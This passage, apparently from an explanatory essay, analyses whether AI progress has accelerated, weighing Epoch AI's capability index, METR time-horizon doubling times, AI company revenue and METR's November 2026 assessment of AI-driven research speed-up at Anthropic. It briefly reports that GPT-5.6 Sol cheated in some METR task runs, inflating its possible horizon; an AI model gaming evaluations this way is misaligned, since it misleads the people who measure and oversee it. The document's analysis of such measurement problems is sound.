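The figure of 6 points a year is much less reliable than the 14, because it depends heavily on GPT-4. In the year after GPT-4 appeared, the best score hardly changed, going from 126.2 to 126.5. The best score among non-reasoning models then rose by 11 points in the following year. Leaving out GPT-4, one of the ten models used to fit the earlier line, raises that line's slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. Reasoning models would then have progressed about 1.3 times as fast as the others instead of 2.2 times, although the jump in September 2024 would be just as large.

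The slow year after GPT-4 really happened, which is a good reason to keep GPT-4 in the fit. But one slow year after a major release is weak evidence of what the normal pace used to be. Progress in non-reasoning models also sped up months before the first reasoning model came out, so reasoning probably can't explain the whole change.

### How doubling times depend on the starting date

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives three doubling times for the longest tasks that models can complete half the time.

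| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

All three trends end at the same point but start at different dates. If growth had been steady, their doubling times would differ only by chance. Instead, the doubling time gets shorter as the start date moves later, as one would expect from acceleration. A forum essay on the update, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year since.

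However, starting in 2024 means starting at the end of the slow year after GPT-4. METR's earlier data, which Epoch AI reprints, show how much this matters. GPT-2's horizon was 0.04 minutes, GPT-4's was 5.4 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was 289 minutes. These figures give a doubling time of about 173 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and 171 days from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, so dividing the record at GPT-4 makes the acceleration disappear. (The data date GPT-2 to its full release. With the date of its announcement, the first figure becomes 211 days and some acceleration returns.)

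The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For the 2026 update, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The revision shortened GPT-4's horizon to 3.5 minutes and lengthened GPT-5's from 137 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time between those two models therefore fell from 187 days to 148.

The horizon is very uncertain for the strongest models. The interval for Opus 4.5 in the earlier data ran from under 2 hours to more than 20, a range of about three and a half doublings. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

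In June 2026, cheating made the uncertainty even larger. The horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted the runs in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The difference is 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every 89 days. METR considers neither figure robust. A chart that included the higher figure would show a large acceleration, which might disappear if the lower figure were used instead.

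### Objections to the measures

A point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index, so finding out what a model with 160 points can do that one with 150 cannot requires going back to the benchmarks. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, but changing them would not change the ratio of 14 to 6. The assumed shape of the curve matters more. If the index stretched the upper part of its range, equal improvements would add more points there, and steady progress would seem to speed up.

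This objection applies less to time horizons, because minutes and hours have a meaning, and time horizons also showed an acceleration in 2024. But the choice of scale still matters. METR and Epoch AI both use a logarithmic scale, while someone who counts the extra hours gained each year would say that progress has been accelerating since 2019.

Another objection is that the measures share errors. The ECI and the mathematics index both draw on Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results, so a flaw in a widely used benchmark could make scores appear to accelerate in both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies. METR's tasks come from a different source, so the smaller acceleration they show is useful support. But all the measures test models from the same few companies. If developers train their models to do well on tests in general, scores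 on every measure could rise faster without an equal gain in ordinary use.

The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have worked hardest. Progress on tasks such as giving good advice or managing a project may not have changed pace. This limits the claim to fields where answers are easy to check, but those fields still matter a great deal, partly because much of AI research is programming.

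In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers a broader measure, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which depends on what customers will pay for rather than on test scores. This revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose.

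For example, if one company earns 9 units and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 1 unit and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Something similar happens in the ECI when reasoning models overtake the others. The record follows whichever group is ahead, so it bends upwards even if each group progresses steadily.

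Another approach is to count discoveries. In an August 2026 METR research note, Cunningham and Rush looked at records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Such counts avoid the problem of scoring models on tests, but they also depend on how many people are looking.

### More compute, new training or help from AI

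None of these trends shows why progress sped up, and the cause affects what is likely to happen next. The simplest possible explanation is more spending on compute, but this works only if compute began to grow faster or developers began to use it differently. Under the scaling laws, steady exponential growth in compute brings only steady progress on a log scale.

The acceleration in 2024 fits well with a change in how developers use compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the behaviour behind successful attempts more likely. This is easiest when a program can check which attempts succeeded, as in mathematics and programming, where the acceleration is clearest. Epoch AI cautions that several things changed within a few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and spent more compute on each answer.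 The data therefore can't isolate the effect of any one change.

Part of this gain may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. A developer that spends a small share of its budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending much faster than the total budget, but only until the share is large. In the notes to its data, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 used about 10% as much compute as the main stage of training. A slide from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 implied a figure of 100% for that model. A company can make that tenfold increase only once. However, growth in the ECI had not slowed by September 2026.

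AI systems could also be speeding up AI research. This would have different consequences from a new training method, because faster research produces better models, which may then speed up research further. Whether this feedback loop would sustain itself depends on how much harder each new improvement is to find. Whitfill and Cunningham, whose work METR summarised in July 2026, modelled this question in a paper on the economics of self-improving AI.

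### Anthropic's estimates of its own speed-up

Anthropic has published more evidence on this than most developers, though not all of it is strong. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's criticisms included a staff survey's small sample and framing. Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys.

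Anthropic then reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive. That conclusion can follow from a common economic formula in which research output is proportional to *C*^*s* × *W*^(1 − *s*), where *C* is the amount of code, *W* is all other work and *s* is the importance of code. Eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^*s*, which is 2 when *s* is one-third and more than 2 when *s* is larger.

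The conclusion depends on Kwa's assumption that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, but AI-written code could easily be longer or less useful. Kwa presents the argument as a personal opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Because the estimate was so close to two, the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" gave readers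 a misleading impression of the company's uncertainty.

The factor of two mattered because the report also set out when increasing automation of research should raise concern. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

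### METR's assessment of November 2026

The most detailed evidence so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 5 November 2026). METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks examining internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

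The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. From October 2025 it rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period includes the first reasoning models, so this would be a further acceleration beyond the one Epoch AI found.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough comparison. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose by 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times the earlier rate. But if the second period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, the increase is 16.4 points a year, 1.3 times the earlier rate. Much of the apparent acceleration in the public data therefore depends on one model.

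The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump with the Mythos model family and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress could explain the results for Anthropic's public models alone, but that this explanation is much less convincing once the unreleased models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw results for three recent unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, which did not include the newest models.

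One company's progress can also speed up without the whole field speeding up. In September 2025, Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5 on the ECI. About a fifth of Anthropic's gain over the next nine months only closed that gap. This is one reason Anthropic's rate could nearly double while Epoch AI's line for all companies remained compatible with steady progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the 80% is a share of the extra speed, and the rate has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR thought other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

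Employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity is different from the speed of a whole company. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the total time falls to

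1/2 + (1/2)/12 = 13/24

of what it was, so the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Experiments that take weeks to run, for example, do not finish sooner because a researcher can write code faster.

METR also gave reasons its estimate might be wrong. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration might be limited to tasks a computer can grade, rather than "messy" ones. Infobae adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. However, METR found no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and was not confident in its conclusion.

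Outsiders can't check the key parts of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would release a report with its own analysis in the following weeks.

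METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though it receives access to models from the companies it works with. Its judgement deserves more weight than a company's description of itself, particularly as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. But readers have to take the attribution to AI largely on trust, whereas they can recalculate Epoch AI's trends from published scores.
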